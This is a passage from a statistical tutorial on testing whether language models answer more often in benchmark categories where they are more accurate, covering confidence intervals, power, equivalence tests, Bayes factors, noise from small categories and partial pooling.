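The data are therefore compatible with a model that answers either much more or much less often in its accurate categories. The *n* in the formula is the number of categories, so the interval would be just as wide with 100,000 questions in each. For Spearman's coefficient, Yu and Hutson give a variance of 1.06/(*n* − 3) for the transformed value when the true correlation is zero. With that variance, the interval is roughly −0.62 to 0.79.

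Fisher's method assumes that the two rates follow a joint normal distribution across categories. If both rates are strongly skewed, for instance if most answer rates are near 100% and a few are very low, the 95% interval may contain the true correlation much less than 95% of the time. Eight categories are too few to check this assumption properly, which is another reason to look at the plot and the rank correlation.

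### Significance and power

The usual test starts from a null hypothesis, here that the true correlation is zero. The analyst computes

*t* = *r*√((*n* − 2)/(1 − *r*²))

and compares it with Student's *t* distribution with *n* − 2 degrees of freedom. In the example *t* is 0.24 and the *p*-value is 0.82. If the true correlation were zero, 82% of such samples would give a coefficient at least this far from zero.

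The 5% threshold determines how far from zero, in either direction, a coefficient must be to count as significant. The last column below gives the true correlation that a test would detect 80% of the time.

| Categories | Smallest significant coefficient | True correlation detected with 80% power |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.81 | 0.92 |
| 8 | 0.71 | 0.85 |
| 10 | 0.63 | 0.79 |
| 42 | 0.30 | 0.42 |

Power is the probability that a test gives a significant result when a correlation of a given size exists. The number of categories required for 80% power is approximately

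*n* = 3 + ((1.96 + 0.84)/*z*)²,

where *z* is the Fisher transform of the true correlation. This gives about 29 categories for a true correlation of 0.5 and 85 for one of 0.3. A benchmark with eight labels would detect a true correlation of 0.5 only 23% of the time, so a non-significant result is the likely outcome even for a model with a fairly strong tendency to answer where it is accurate. With the 42 topics of AA-Omniscience, the chance of detecting a correlation of 0.5 is 93%, but for 0.3 it is only about even.

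Low power also inflates the correlations that reach significance. With eight categories, a positive correlation must be at least 0.71 to be significant, so if the true correlation is 0.5, every significant positive estimate is at least 40% too high. If researchers reported only significant results, published correlations from small sets of categories would exaggerate the relationship.

Testing 20 models on the same eight categories does not provide 160 independent points, because the models answer the same questions. Differences between models can also create a correlation that exists within none of them. In Pan and colleagues' SimpleQA results, for example, GPT-4.1 answered far more often than Claude Sonnet 4 but was less accurate when it did. Plotting both models' categories together would show a negative correlation, even if each model answered more often in the categories where it was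 more accurate. An analyst therefore has to calculate the correlation separately for each model. Even then, an analyst who tests 20 models at the 5% level should expect about one significant result if all the true correlations are zero.

### Are the categories a sample or the whole set?

Fisher's interval treats the eight categories as a random sample from a wider set of possible categories. That is appropriate if the analyst wants to know whether the model tends to answer more often in fields where it is more accurate, including fields the benchmark omits. It is less appropriate if the analyst cares only about these eight, as a law firm might if they were the only areas of law in which it used the model.

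Statisticians make the same distinction in experiments. *Randomization Inference* (2024) contrasts units from a "superpopulation", an imagined unlimited supply, with units from a finite population. When researchers observe every unit in a finite population, the choice of units adds no uncertainty. In a benchmark with a fixed set of categories, uncertainty still remains because each category contains only some of the questions it could have included.

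The bootstrap can estimate this uncertainty. Within each category, a computer draws questions at random, putting each back before the next draw, until it has as many as the category originally had. It then recalculates the rates and *r*, and repeats this perhaps 10,000 times. The interval spans the middle 95% of the resulting coefficients. Each draw should take a question's whole row, so that the decision to answer stays with the grade, and should keep related questions together as a group. Miller considers the bootstrap unnecessary for a simple average over many questions but accepts it for more complicated estimates, and a correlation between category rates is one of these.

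In the example, with 1,000 questions per category, the choice of questions gives *r* a standard error of about 0.12. This produces an interval of roughly −0.15 to 0.34, while Fisher's method gives −0.65 to 0.75. The results are therefore fairly informative about these eight categories but nearly uninformative about fields in general. Adding questions would narrow the first interval, but narrowing the second would require more categories.

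A model may also give different answers when asked the same question twice. A bootstrap of questions includes this variation, which the tester can reduce by running each question several times and averaging the scores. Miller calculates that when answers are scored right or wrong and the model's chance of success is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across questions, two runs per question cut the variance of the average score by a third. More runs can't cut it by more than two thirds, because the rest comes from the choice of questions. Setting the model to always give its most probable answer is a poor substitute for repeated runs, because it changes the behaviour under study and can increase the variation between questions.

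### Two ways to shuffle

A permutation test replaces the *t* distribution with shuffled versions of the data. For a correlation across categories, the analyst keeps the answer rates in place, shuffles the accuracies among the categories and recomputes *r* each time. A computer can try all 40,320 arrangements of eight categories, while for 42 topics a random sample of several thousand is enough. The *p*-value is the share of arrangements that give a coefficient at least as far from zero as the observed one. In the example it is about 0.8, close to the result of the *t* test.

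The test's null hypothesis is that answer rate and accuracy are independent across categories, which is a stronger claim than zero correlation. For example, if accuracy is always moderate where the answer rate is average, but may be very high or very low where the answer rate is extreme, the two could be uncorrelated without being independent. *Randomization Inference* explains that in such cases *r* may vary more from sample to sample than it does across shuffles of the data, so an analyst finds too many significant correlations and may get their sign wrong.

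The remedy is to divide *r*, in the real data and in every shuffle, by an estimate of its own variability:

*τ* = √[*m*(*a*²*c*²) / (*m*(*a*²) × *m*(*c*²))],

where *a* and *c* are the distances from the two means and *m* denotes an average over categories. Yu and Hutson tested the equivalent correction for Spearman's coefficient in simulations. It kept the rate of false positives close to the intended 5% for all the distributions they tried, even with ten observations. By contrast, a formula designed for large samples gave 12% false positives with ten observations, although the simulated data were normal and independent.

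An analyst could instead shuffle the topic labels among the individual questions, keeping each question's grade and each category's size the same. The null hypothesis is now that topic labels are unrelated to the model's replies, so every category has the same underlying answer rate and accuracy. This is clearly false in the example, where answer rates run from 55% to 90%. With 1,000 questions per category, random labels would produce answer rates within a few points of 72.5%.

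Rejecting that hypothesis does not show that willingness tracks accuracy. The result also depends on which statistic the analyst computes after each shuffle. The sum of products in the numerator of *r* is 50 in the example, while shuffled labels typically give a value within about 7 of zero, so a test on that sum would be highly significant. That significance would come from large differences between topics combined with a correlation of only 0.10. A test on *r* itself would give a *p*-value of about 0.8, because *r* divides by the spread of the rates and so ignores how much larger the real differences are than the shuffled ones. Shuffling accuracies among categories tests the correlation, while shuffling labels among questions can test whether categories differ at all, for instance by comparing the variance of the answer rates with its shuffled values.

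Overall accuracy needs a modified shuffle because it is the answer rate multiplied by accuracy on answered questions. Shuffling overall accuracies among categories would remove this arithmetical link along with any real one, so the correlation of 0.85 in the example would appear significant. The analyst should instead shuffle accuracy on answered questions, multiply each shuffled value by the answer rate of its new category, and then compute the correlation. The shuffled coefficients centre on roughly 0.85, so the observed value is about what the arithmetical link alone would produce.

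### Arguing that there is no correlation

With eight categories, a *p*-value of 0.82 does not show that the model's willingness is unrelated to its accuracy. Researchers in other fields often mistake a non-significant result for evidence of no effect. Lakens (2017), in *Equivalence Tests*, found 108 articles in one psychology journal that contained the words "no effect", and almost all of them based that conclusion on a non-significant result. To support a claim that there is no correlation, researchers have to show that the data are incompatible with any correlation large enough to matter.

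An equivalence test does this with bounds on either side of zero, set at the smallest correlation of interest. Lakens recommends fixing the bounds in advance and offers 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5, the conventional small, medium and large correlations, as a fallback for researchers with no better basis. For correlations across categories, a more practical basis is how often the correlation would lead a user to the more accurate category. Suppose a user compares two categories at random and trusts the model more in the one where it answers more often. If answer rate and accuracy are jointly normal across categories, the user picks the more accurate one with probability ½ + arcsin(*r*)/π, which is 53% for a correlation of 0.1, 60% for 0.3 and 67% for 0.5. An analyst who considers 60% barely better than a coin toss could set the bounds at ±0.3.

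The procedure consists of two one-sided tests, one against each bound. After transforming the observed correlation and the bounds with Fisher's formula, the analyst computes

*Z*<sub>L</sub> = (*z*<sub>r</sub> − *z*<sub>L</sub>)√(*n* − 3) and *Z*<sub>U</sub> = (*z*<sub>r</sub> − *z*<sub>U</sub>)√(*n* − 3).

Concluding at the 5% level that the correlation lies between the bounds requires *Z*<sub>L</sub> to be above 1.645 and *Z*<sub>U</sub> to be below −1.645. With bounds of ±0.3, the values in the example are 0.91 and −0.48 (*p* = 0.18 and 0.32), so neither condition is met. The same is true with bounds of ±0.5, where the values are 1.44 and −1.01. The 90% confidence interval leads to the same conclusion, since the test succeeds only if the whole interval lies between the bounds, and here it runs from −0.56 to 0.68. The correlation is neither significantly different from zero nor demonstrably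 close to it, which Lakens calls an "undetermined" outcome.

No other data from eight categories could have given a much better result, because the 90% interval would extend from −0.63 to 0.63 even if the observed correlation were exactly zero. With 42 topics, the test can show that the correlation lies within ±0.3, but only if the observed correlation is within about 0.05 of zero. To have an 80% chance of showing this when the true correlation is zero, the test needs about 93 categories.

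An analyst interested only in the eight categories, however, can rule out a strong correlation among them. The uncertainty from the choice of questions gives a 90% interval of roughly −0.11 to 0.30, which is well inside bounds of ±0.5 but reaches the edge of ±0.3. A published claim that there is no correlation should therefore state the bounds used and whether it applies beyond the categories tested.

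A Bayes factor compares how probable the data are under two hypotheses. Wagenmakers and colleagues compare a correlation of exactly zero with an alternative in which every value from −1 to 1 is equally likely before the data are seen. A Bayes factor of 8.5 in favour of zero means that the data are 8.5 times as probable under zero correlation as under the alternative. In the eight-category example, the factor in favour of zero is about 2.3. If the two hypotheses were equally likely at the start, this would raise the probability of zero correlation to 70%, which is weak support.

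| Categories | Narrowest bounds an equivalence test could support | Largest possible Bayes factor for zero |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | ±0.74 | 2.0 |
| 8 | ±0.63 | 2.3 |
| 10 | ±0.55 | 2.6 |
| 42 | ±0.26 | 5.2 |

Both limits assume an observed correlation of exactly zero, the most favourable case. A Bayes factor of 10 for a correlation of zero would require nearly 160 categories, more than any benchmark described earlier has.

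Large samples do not guarantee a clear answer either. Wagenmakers and colleagues applied the method to nine studies, with 3,073 participants in total, that tested whether lonely people take warmer baths and showers. One study of 480 people found a correlation of −0.01, and the Bayes factor favoured zero correlation by 17 to 1. Another, of 494 people, found a correlation of 0.10. Its *p*-value of 0.03 would normally count as evidence for a correlation, but the Bayes factor favoured zero by 1.7 to 1, which is too weak to settle whether a correlation exists.

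The alternative hypothesis can also be one-sided. If the claim is that models answer more where they are more accurate, only positive correlations support it, so the alternative can spread its probability evenly from 0 to 1. This gives a factor of about 2.0 in the example. A negative correlation would give a higher factor in favour of zero, because it would fit a positive relationship even less well. That higher factor would not show that willingness and accuracy are unrelated, since a model that answers more where it is less accurate would also produce it. The two-sided version avoids this problem.

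Critics object that the result depends on the alternative hypothesis the analyst chooses. In the example, limiting the alternative to correlations between −0.5 and 0.5 reduces the Bayes factor for zero correlation from 2.3 to 1.3. Wagenmakers and colleagues recommend repeating the calculation over a range of plausible alternatives and treating the data as inconclusive if the answer changes substantially. *A tutorial on Bayesian hypothesis testing of correlation coefficients* (Mulder, Pfadt and Wagenmakers, 2025) shows how to run such tests in JASP, a statistics program.

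Wagenmakers and colleagues in turn criticise equivalence tests for leading to a yes-or-no decision without measuring the strength of the evidence. Lakens regards the two approaches as ways to answer complementary questions and sees no problem with reporting both. For correlations across categories, the equivalence test has the advantage that researchers can set its bounds to reflect what users need. The correlation between a model's answer rates and its accuracy is very unlikely to be exactly zero, and a user deciding whether to rely on answer rates needs to know only whether it is too small to be useful.

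## How do small categories distort the correlation?

A model might attempt 60% of all possible law questions but only 6 of the 14 (43%) in a particular benchmark. This sampling error is small with 1,000 questions per category, as in the eight-category example. Most real categories are much smaller, so the plotted rates are partly sampling error. This lowers the correlation if the errors in answer rate and accuracy are unrelated, but it can raise the correlation if both rates come from the same questions.

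### Noise pulls the correlation towards zero

The psychologist Charles Spearman worked out the size of the first effect in 1904. According to *Charles Spearman* (Revelle, 2014), earlier experiments had failed to find a correlation between simple mental tasks and ratings of intelligence. Spearman concluded that the low correlations reflected poor measurement more than the underlying relationship.

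Spearman treated each score as a true value plus an error. As *An Introduction to the theory of statistics* explains, errors that are unrelated to anything else don't change the covariance of two measures, but they do increase the standard deviation of each. The correlation is the covariance divided by both standard deviations, so it falls. How far it falls depends on the reliability of each measure, which is the share of its variation that reflects real differences. For a rate near *p*, measured on *n* questions per category, with a real standard deviation of *σ* between categories, reliability is approximately

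*R* = *σ*² / (*σ*² + *p*(1 − *p*)/*n*).

If *R*<sub>A</sub> is the reliability of the answer rate and *R*<sub>F</sub> that of forced-answer accuracy, then Spearman's formula is

expected *r* = true *r* × √(*R*<sub>A</sub> × *R*<sub>F</sub>).

Suppose a model's real answer rate and real forced-answer accuracy each vary between categories with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points around 50%, their true correlation is 0.8, and the errors in the two measured rates are unrelated. With 14 questions per category, the real variance is 0.01 and sampling adds 0.25/14, or about 0.018, so the reliability of each rate is only 0.36. The table below uses these assumptions, and its first three rows use the category sizes of AA-Omniscience's public sample, its version 1.1 and its original version.

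| Questions per category | Standard error of each rate | Reliability | Expected correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 13.4 points | 0.36 | 0.29 |
| 71 | 5.9 points | 0.74 | 0.59 |
| 143 | 4.2 points | 0.85 | 0.68 |
| 1,000 | 1.6 points | 0.98 | 0.78 |

Adding more categories of the same size doesn't correct the distortion. With 400 categories of 14 questions each, the analyst would get a narrow confidence interval around 0.29, which is the wrong value.

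These figures assume that accuracy is measured on every question, as it is when the model must answer them all. If accuracy is measured only on the questions the model chooses to answer, the sample is smaller. At an average answer rate of 50%, a true correlation of 0.8 would appear as about 0.22 with 14 questions per category and 0.64 with 143. If the model answers 70% of the questions in one category of 14 and 30% in another, its accuracy is based on about ten answers in the first and four in the second. Accuracy is therefore least reliable in the categories the model answers least, which matter most for deciding whether it was right to decline to answer.

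Reliability depends on how much the categories really differ, as well as on their size. Accuracy on answered questions varies by less than 6 points in the eight-category example, so with 100 questions per category instead of 1,000, about half of the measured variation would be noise. Answer rates have a similar problem in models that rarely decline. If the rates vary by 1.5 points around 97%, 143 questions per category give a reliability of only about 0.5.

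Spearman's formula also works in reverse. An analyst who observes a correlation of 0.29 and knows that both reliabilities are 0.36 can divide 0.29 by 0.36 to recover the true correlation of 0.8. But the division also widens the confidence interval. With 42 categories, Fisher's interval around 0.29 runs from about −0.02 to 0.55, and the corrected interval runs from about −0.05 to 1.5. Correlations can't exceed 1, so the corrected interval doesn't rule out any positive correlation.

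### Easy questions can raise both rates at once

If the two rates are measured on the same questions, their errors are probably related. When a category happens to contain unusually easy questions, the model will probably attempt more of them and also get more right when forced to answer, making both rates too high. Unusually hard questions make both rates too low. Across categories, these shared errors look like a tendency to answer more where the model is more accurate.

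The size of the effect depends on *φ*, the correlation between attempting a question and getting it right when forced, calculated over the questions within a category. This is one measure of question-level discrimination. If *φ* is similar in all categories, the expected correlation becomes

true *r* × √(*R*<sub>A</sub> × *R*<sub>F</sub>) + *φ* × √((1 − *R*<sub>A</sub>) × (1 − *R*<sub>F</sub>)).

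The first term is Spearman's, and the second comes from the shared questions. In the example, *φ* would be 0.5 if the model typically got 75% of the questions it attempts right and would have got 25% of those it skips right.

| Questions per category | Expected *r* if the true correlation is 0 | Expected *r* if the true correlation is 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| 14 | 0.32 | 0.61 |
| 71 | 0.13 | 0.72 |
| 143 | 0.07 | 0.76 |
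| 1,000 | 0.01 | 0.79 |

With 14 questions per category, a model whose answer rates are unrelated to its accuracy across categories would show a correlation of about 0.32. A model with a true correlation of 0.8 would show about 0.29 if its answer rates and accuracy were measured on separate sets of 14 questions.

In the extreme case, an analyst sorts all the questions at random into 42 categories. These categories have no real differences, so reliability is zero and the expected correlation is *φ*, however large the categories are. If *φ* is 0.5, the correlation will be about 0.5 on average. A correlation of this size between answer rate and forced-answer accuracy may therefore show only that the model chooses well which individual questions to answer. *φ* is also the baseline for any test that shuffles topic labels among questions and recomputes *r*, because the shuffled values centre on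 *φ* rather than zero.

This problem also affects overall accuracy, which is already linked arithmetically to the answer rate. Accuracy on answered questions largely avoids it. A category with many easy questions gets more attempts, but if the questions are independent draws, more attempts don't make each one more likely to succeed. Clusters of related questions can cause the problem again. If half of a geography category concerned towns the model knew well, the model would attempt more of the questions and be right more often when it did.

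### Taking each rate from a different half

The remedy is to measure the two rates on different questions. Within each category, the analyst randomly splits the questions in half, takes the answer rate from one half and the forced-answer accuracy from the other, and then computes the correlation across categories. The analyst then swaps the halves, averages the two correlations, and repeats this with perhaps 100 random splits so that the result doesn't depend on a single split. Related questions should stay in the same half, or their shared difficulty will affect both rates again.

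The errors in the two rates now come from different questions, so the *φ* term disappears, but each rate is based on half as many questions. With 142 questions per category and a true correlation of 0.8, the expected correlation is 0.59, as in the table's row for 71 questions. The halves can also be used to correct for this reduction. In the example, the correlation between the two halves would be about 0.74 for answer rates and the same for accuracy. These two correlations estimate the reliability of each rate when it is measured on 71 questions. Dividing 0.59 by √(0.74 × 0.74) gives about 0.8, the true correlation.

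Psychologists use the Spearman–Brown formula, 2*h*/(1 + *h*), to calculate the reliability of the full set from the correlation *h* between its halves. When *h* is 0.74, the formula gives 0.85, the value for 143 questions in the first table. But with 14 questions per category, each half has only seven, and the expected correlation falls to 0.18. Correcting it multiplies both the estimate and its error by more than four.

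### Fourteen questions per topic

AA-Omniscience's public sample could easily lead an analyst into both errors, because its 600 questions are labeled with 42 topics and its results agree well with the full benchmark. Jackson and colleagues selected the sample so that models' overall results would be close to their results on all 6,000 questions. It is therefore sufficient for an overall indication, but they warn that it is not sufficient for results by domain or category.

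The standard errors explain the difference. For a rate near 50%, the standard error is about 2 points over 600 questions, 5 points over a domain of 100 and 13 points over a topic of 14. The most cautious of the 36 models in the original test attempted 42% of the questions, and the next most cautious 65%. On the public sample, their accuracy on answered questions in a typical topic would be based on about six and nine answers, respectively. Jackson and colleagues also ran the full benchmark ten times with several models and found that the overall index barely changed. That supports their decision to publish scores from a single run, but the runs used the same questions, so they can't show whether a topic's score would be similar on new ones.

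Comparing categories takes more questions than general advice on evaluations suggests. Miller calculates that, under plausible assumptions, detecting a 3-point difference between two models 80% of the time takes about 1,000 questions. Both models answer the same questions, which cancels much of the variation in difficulty. Two categories contain different questions, so detecting a 3-point difference between rates near 50% equally often would take about 4,400 questions in each. With 143 questions per topic, the difference would have to be about 17 points to be detected 80% of the time, and with 14 it would have to exceed 50 points.

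Even the error bars on individual rates become unreliable at these sizes. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, tested the usual interval, the rate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, on simulated evaluations with 3 to 100 questions. With 100 questions, the nominal 95% intervals contained the true accuracy only 92.5% of the time, and with fewer questions they contained it less often. They stress that a large benchmark can still have small subdivisions. FrontierMath, a set of about 300 advanced mathematics problems, has 23 categories, some with fewer than three problems.

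The usual formula fails most visibly at the extremes. If a model attempts all 14 questions in a topic, its standard error is zero, as though the answer rate were certain to be 100%. Bowyer and colleagues recommend either the Wilson interval,

(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*),

with *z* = 1.96, or a Bayesian interval that treats all rates as equally likely before the data are seen. For 14 attempts out of 14, both run from about 78% to 100%. Miller recommends the usual formula, but the disagreement is limited to small samples, since Bowyer and colleagues accept it for benchmarks with thousands of questions.

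Better intervals for each category don't correct the correlation across categories. Bootstrapping the questions distorts it further, because resampling adds more noise to rates that are already noisy. In the example, where the true correlation is 0.8, measuring the two rates on separate sets of 14 questions would give a correlation of about 0.29, and the bootstrapped correlations would centre on about 0.18. Bowyer and colleagues also found that bootstrap intervals are too narrow in small samples.

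### The Metacognitive Profile Atlas

In *The Metacognitive Profile Atlas*, Cacioli (2026) gave 33 models 1,500 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of 57 academic and professional subjects. The questions came in equal numbers from six domains: applied and professional subjects, factual recall, formal reasoning, humanities, natural science, and social and moral subjects. The models had to answer every question and state their confidence from 0 to 100, so the Atlas measures stated confidence rather than answer rate, but its categories raise the same statistical problems.

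For each model and domain, Cacioli calculated the probability that the model gave higher confidence to a randomly chosen correct answer than to a randomly chosen wrong one. This measure, called AUROC, is 0.5 when confidence is uninformative and 1 when it separates right answers from wrong ones perfectly. A model's profile consists of six AUROC values, one for each domain, and might suggest, for example, that its confidence is informative on law questions but not on physics questions.

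AUROC compares right answers with wrong ones, and accurate models give few wrong answers, even in a domain of 250 questions. The 198 combinations of model and domain had a median of 20 errors. Twenty-eight of them had fewer than ten, and one had only two. Answer rates can have the same weakness, since a model that attempts 95% of 250 questions skips only about 12.

Cacioli split the questions at random and compared each model's profile in one half with its profile in the other. Over 50 splits, the median correlation was 0.157, or 0.27 after the Spearman–Brown adjustment for the halved number of questions. A model's apparent strengths and weaknesses in one half were therefore a poor guide to those in the other, but AUROC over all domains together was fairly stable, with a correlation of 0.868 between halves across models.

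The ordering of domains was more consistent when averaged over the 33 models. Confidence was most informative on applied and professional questions (mean AUROC 0.750) and least informative on natural science (0.662) and formal reasoning (0.655). The applied domain ranked first in all 500 bootstrap resamples. The middle of the ordering was less certain, and the applied domain's lead over factual recall was not significant after correcting for multiple comparisons.

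Even the applied domain's lead is less secure than it appears from the 500 out of 500 result. All the models answered the same questions, so averaging over models can't remove the effect of an unusual set of questions. Cacioli describes resampling within each combination of model and domain, which implies that the draws differed from model to model. If so, the procedure understated the error the models share. In a comparison of individual subjects, the applied ones did not rank significantly higher than the formal and scientific ones (*p* = 0.18).

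In the Atlas, domains with higher average accuracy tended to have lower average AUROC, with a rank correlation of −0.31. With only six domains, the *p*-value is roughly 0.55 and an approximate 95% interval runs from −0.9 to 0.7. Within models, the correlation between accuracy and AUROC was 0.01. Cacioli concludes from these two results that accuracy does not simply explain the ordering of the domains. The first result is too imprecise to support that conclusion, and noise weakens the second. If the reliability of a profile is about 0.27, Spearman's correction widens even an optimistic interval for the within-model correlation to about ±0.3.

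A bootstrap interval can be misleadingly narrow when a category contains few wrong answers. Gemini 2.5 Pro had an AUROC of 0.889 on applied questions and 0.485 on natural science, where the bootstrap interval was 0.470 to 0.497. Cacioli concludes that the difference is not sampling noise, but the science figure is based on only seven wrong answers. If the model gave all seven with the same very high confidence, every resample would contain the same kind of error, and the bootstrap would produce an interval this narrow. An eighth wrong answer given with low confidence could have raised the estimate noticeably.

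The other model, GLM-5, appeared to have unusually informative confidence in the humanities, with an AUROC of 0.818 based on three errors. A rerun on the same questions three months later gave 0.792, based on two errors, and ranked the six domains similarly (a rank correlation of 0.77). The profile was repeatable on those questions, but the rerun couldn't show whether it would appear on others, so splitting the questions is a stricter test.

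A software default created the most striking profile in the first version of the Atlas. The program that extracted confidence values entered 50 when it found none in a reply. This happened in 980 of the 1,500 replies from GPT-oss-120B, which never gave 50 as its own confidence. The resulting AUROC was 0.530, close to chance, and the first version described this as a distinct kind of failure in the model. Without the default values, the AUROC was 0.800 on 518 replies. Cacioli withdrew the earlier interpretation and advises against interpreting the new domain profile too, because the share of missing values ranged from 59% to 74% across domains and only two errors remained in formal reasoning.

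Grading software could also distort answer rates if it counted unreadable or interrupted replies as abstentions. The error would be largest in categories where formatting problems are most common, such as those with formulas or code. A split-half test would not reveal the error, because it would appear in both halves. Researchers should therefore report the number of such replies in each category alongside the results.

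The Atlas's data are too sparse to establish each model's pattern across fields, but models could still have stable differences between fields. *Metacognition in LLMs* (2026), a survey, cites other work by Cacioli as early evidence that such patterns exist and differ between models. That work used a different measure, which adjusts for the model's accuracy. An analyst would still want to check whether a model's pattern recurs on a second set of questions before relying on it.

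### Dropping small categories or merging them

The simplest response to small categories is to leave them out. The reliability formula suggests a minimum size:

*n* = (*p*(1 − *p*)/*σ*²) × *R*/(1 − *R*).

When rates are around 50% and their true standard deviation across categories is 10 points, a reliability of 0.8 requires 100 questions per category and 0.9 requires 225. If the true standard deviation is only 5 points, those numbers rise to 400 and 900. So no single minimum category size suits every model, and a high minimum may leave too few categories for a useful test.

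Cut-offs based on a model's replies also change which data remain in the analysis. Cacioli repeated the analysis using only model-domain combinations with at least ten errors. This kept 170 of the 198 combinations, but only 18 of the 33 models still had all six domains. The applied domain still ranked first and formal reasoning last, which suggests that the noisiest combinations did not cause this ordering. However, the cut-off mostly removes accurate models, so the result applies to a less accurate group than the original.

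Merging small categories keeps all the data, but the choice of which to merge can determine the result. Geographers call this the modifiable areal unit problem. Many of the boundaries they use, such as those of census areas, are artificial, and redrawing them changes the data. According to *The Modifiable Areal Unit Problem (MAUP)* (Wong, 2004), researchers had noticed aspects of the problem by 1934, and the name dates from a 1979 study by Openshaw and Taylor of how correlations vary with the boundaries.

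In the eight-category example, the correlation between answer rate and accuracy on answered questions is 0.10. An analyst could combine the categories into four pairs and recalculate both rates from the pooled replies:

| Pairs of categories | Correlation |
|---|---|
| 1 and 2, 3 and 4, 5 and 6, 7 and 8 | 0.33 |
| 1 and 4, 2 and 8, 3 and 6, 5 and 7 | 0.96 |
| 1 and 5, 2 and 3, 4 and 7, 6 and 8 | −0.86 |

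Sampling noise contributes little to this, since each pair contains 2,000 questions. The analyst can get almost any correlation because the subjects can be paired in 105 ways and each plot has only four points. Someone who looks at the results before merging subjects could therefore find a grouping that supports either conclusion, perhaps unintentionally, because most pairs of school subjects have something in common.

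Any merging of small categories should follow a scheme fixed before grading, such as AA-Omniscience's six domains. Even then, subjects grouped under a sensible label may not behave alike. In the Atlas, the average correlation across models between two subjects' AUROC values was 0.173, whether or not the subjects were in the same domain.

### Partial pooling

Partial pooling keeps every category but gives less weight to those with little data. It treats the categories' real rates as draws from a common distribution and moves each measured rate towards the overall average, pulling less reliable rates more strongly. For example, if the average answer rate is 50% and a model attempts 12 of 14 questions in a topic (86%), a reliability of 0.36 gives an estimate of about 63%. The same rate measured on 143 questions, with a reliability of 0.85, would give about 80%.

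Correlating these adjusted rates would not remove the attenuation. If all categories are the same size, the adjustment shrinks every rate's distance from the average by the same proportion, which leaves *r* unchanged. The analyst instead needs to model both rates together and estimate the correlation between the real rates as part of that model.

Medical researchers have such a model for combining studies of diagnostic tests. Each study reports the test's sensitivity, the share of ill people it correctly identifies, and its specificity, the share of healthy people it correctly clears. A study that uses a lower threshold for a positive result usually finds higher sensitivity and lower specificity, so analysing the two separately would lose information. *Bivariate analysis of sensitivity and specificity produces informative summary measures in diagnostic reviews* (Reitsma et al., 2005) analyses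 them jointly with a random-effects model, which allows the true sensitivity and specificity to vary between studies and includes the correlation between the two.

For a benchmark, categories take the place of studies. Suppose category *i* has *n*ᵢ questions, *a*ᵢ attempts and *k*ᵢ correct answers. A version that uses the counts directly is

*a*ᵢ ~ Binomial(*n*ᵢ, *A*ᵢ)

*k*ᵢ ~ Binomial(*a*ᵢ, *C*ᵢ)

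(logit *A*ᵢ, logit *C*ᵢ) ~ Normal(*μ*, Σ).

*A*ᵢ is the true answer rate in category *i*, and *C*ᵢ is the true accuracy on answered questions. The logit, ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)), converts a rate between 0 and 1 into a number that can take any value. The pair *μ* contains the averages, and Σ describes how much the two true rates vary between categories and how they correlate. The first two lines account for sampling noise, so the correlation in Σ estimates the true correlation on the logit scale. A category with four answered questions affects this estimate less than one with 100, and a category with none still contributes its answer rate.

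Answer rate and forced-answer accuracy are measured on the same questions, so their sampling errors are related. In a diagnostic study, the sampling errors in sensitivity and specificity are independent because the two are measured on different people. If the analyst modeled answer rate and forced-answer accuracy as two separate binomials, some of the shared error would appear as a real correlation. To avoid this, the analyst can either calculate the two rates from different halves of the questions in each category or model four counts per category: attempted and right, attempted and wrong, skipped but right when forced, and skipped and wrong when forced.

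Bowyer and colleagues tested a simpler Bayesian model of this kind, with one rate that varies between groups of related questions. Of the methods they tried on grouped questions, only this one gave accurate intervals at every sample size. The comparison favoured it because they had generated the data from the same model. Real categories may not follow the distribution this model assumes, especially if a language model answers normally in most fields and almost never in one or two.

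Partial pooling also can't make up for a shortage of categories. With only eight, the data barely constrain the correlation in Σ, and the estimate may go to +1 or −1 or depend heavily on the prior, the distribution assumed before seeing the data. The method has enough data to be useful with 42 topics of 143 questions each. An analyst can test it by simulating replies with a known correlation and the benchmark's category sizes, then checking how closely the method recovers that correlation.

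## Can a model choose its questions well and still show no correlation?

A model can choose very well which questions to answer and still show no correlation across categories between its answer rate and its accuracy on answered questions. This can happen even with unlimited questions in every category, so a low correlation is not always the result of noise.

Suppose a model knows a share *k* of the questions in each category. It correctly answers 80% of the questions it knows, and would correctly answer 10% of the others if it had to. It can tell which questions it knows, so it answers all of those and skips the rest. The table shows this model, Model 1, in three categories.

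| Category | Answer rate (*k*) | Accuracy on answered questions | Accuracy on skipped questions, when forced | Forced-answer accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 80% | 10% | 38% |
| 2 | 60% | 80% | 10% | 52% |
| 3 | 80% | 80% | 10% | 66% |

Forced-answer accuracy is 0.8*k* + 0.1(1 − *k*), or 0.1 + 0.7*k*. It rises linearly with the answer rate, so their correlation is +1. Accuracy on answered questions is 80% in every category, so the answer rate can't predict it. Pearson's coefficient is undefined here because the formula would divide by zero. In a real benchmark, sampling error would scatter the measured accuracies around 80%, and the coefficient would differ from zero only by chance. With 42 categories, it would lie between about −0.30 and 0.30 in 95% of cases.

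The correlation disappears because the model chooses its questions so well. If it answered every question, it would be right on 38% in the first category and 66% in the third. It skips the questions it would get wrong, so this difference doesn't appear in the accuracy of the answers users see. The eight-category example, where *r* is 0.10, is a less extreme case.

### How a perfect rule can reverse the sign

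Model 1 has only two kinds of question. In a more general threshold model, each question has its own chance of being answered correctly, and the language model answers if that chance exceeds a threshold *t*. The answer rate is the share of questions above the threshold, and accuracy on answered questions is the average chance of a correct answer among those questions.

A threshold is the best possible rule when wrong answers carry a fixed penalty. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) proposes telling models to answer only if they are more than *t* confident. A correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs *t*/(1 − *t*) points. If the chance of being right is *p*, the expected score for answering is

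*p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*),

which is positive exactly when *p* is greater than *t*. A threshold of 0.9 corresponds to a penalty of 9 points, and a threshold of 0.5 to a penalty of 1. The Omniscience Index of Jackson and colleagues deducts one point for a wrong answer, so a model that wanted the highest score would answer whenever it was more likely to be right than wrong.

Suppose a model answers a question only when its chance of being right is above 50%. In category A, it has a 60% chance of being right on every question, so it answers them all and gets 60% right. In category B, it has a 95% chance on half of the questions and a 20% chance on the other half, so it answers only the first half and gets 95% of those right. The model therefore answers less often in the category where its answers are more accurate.

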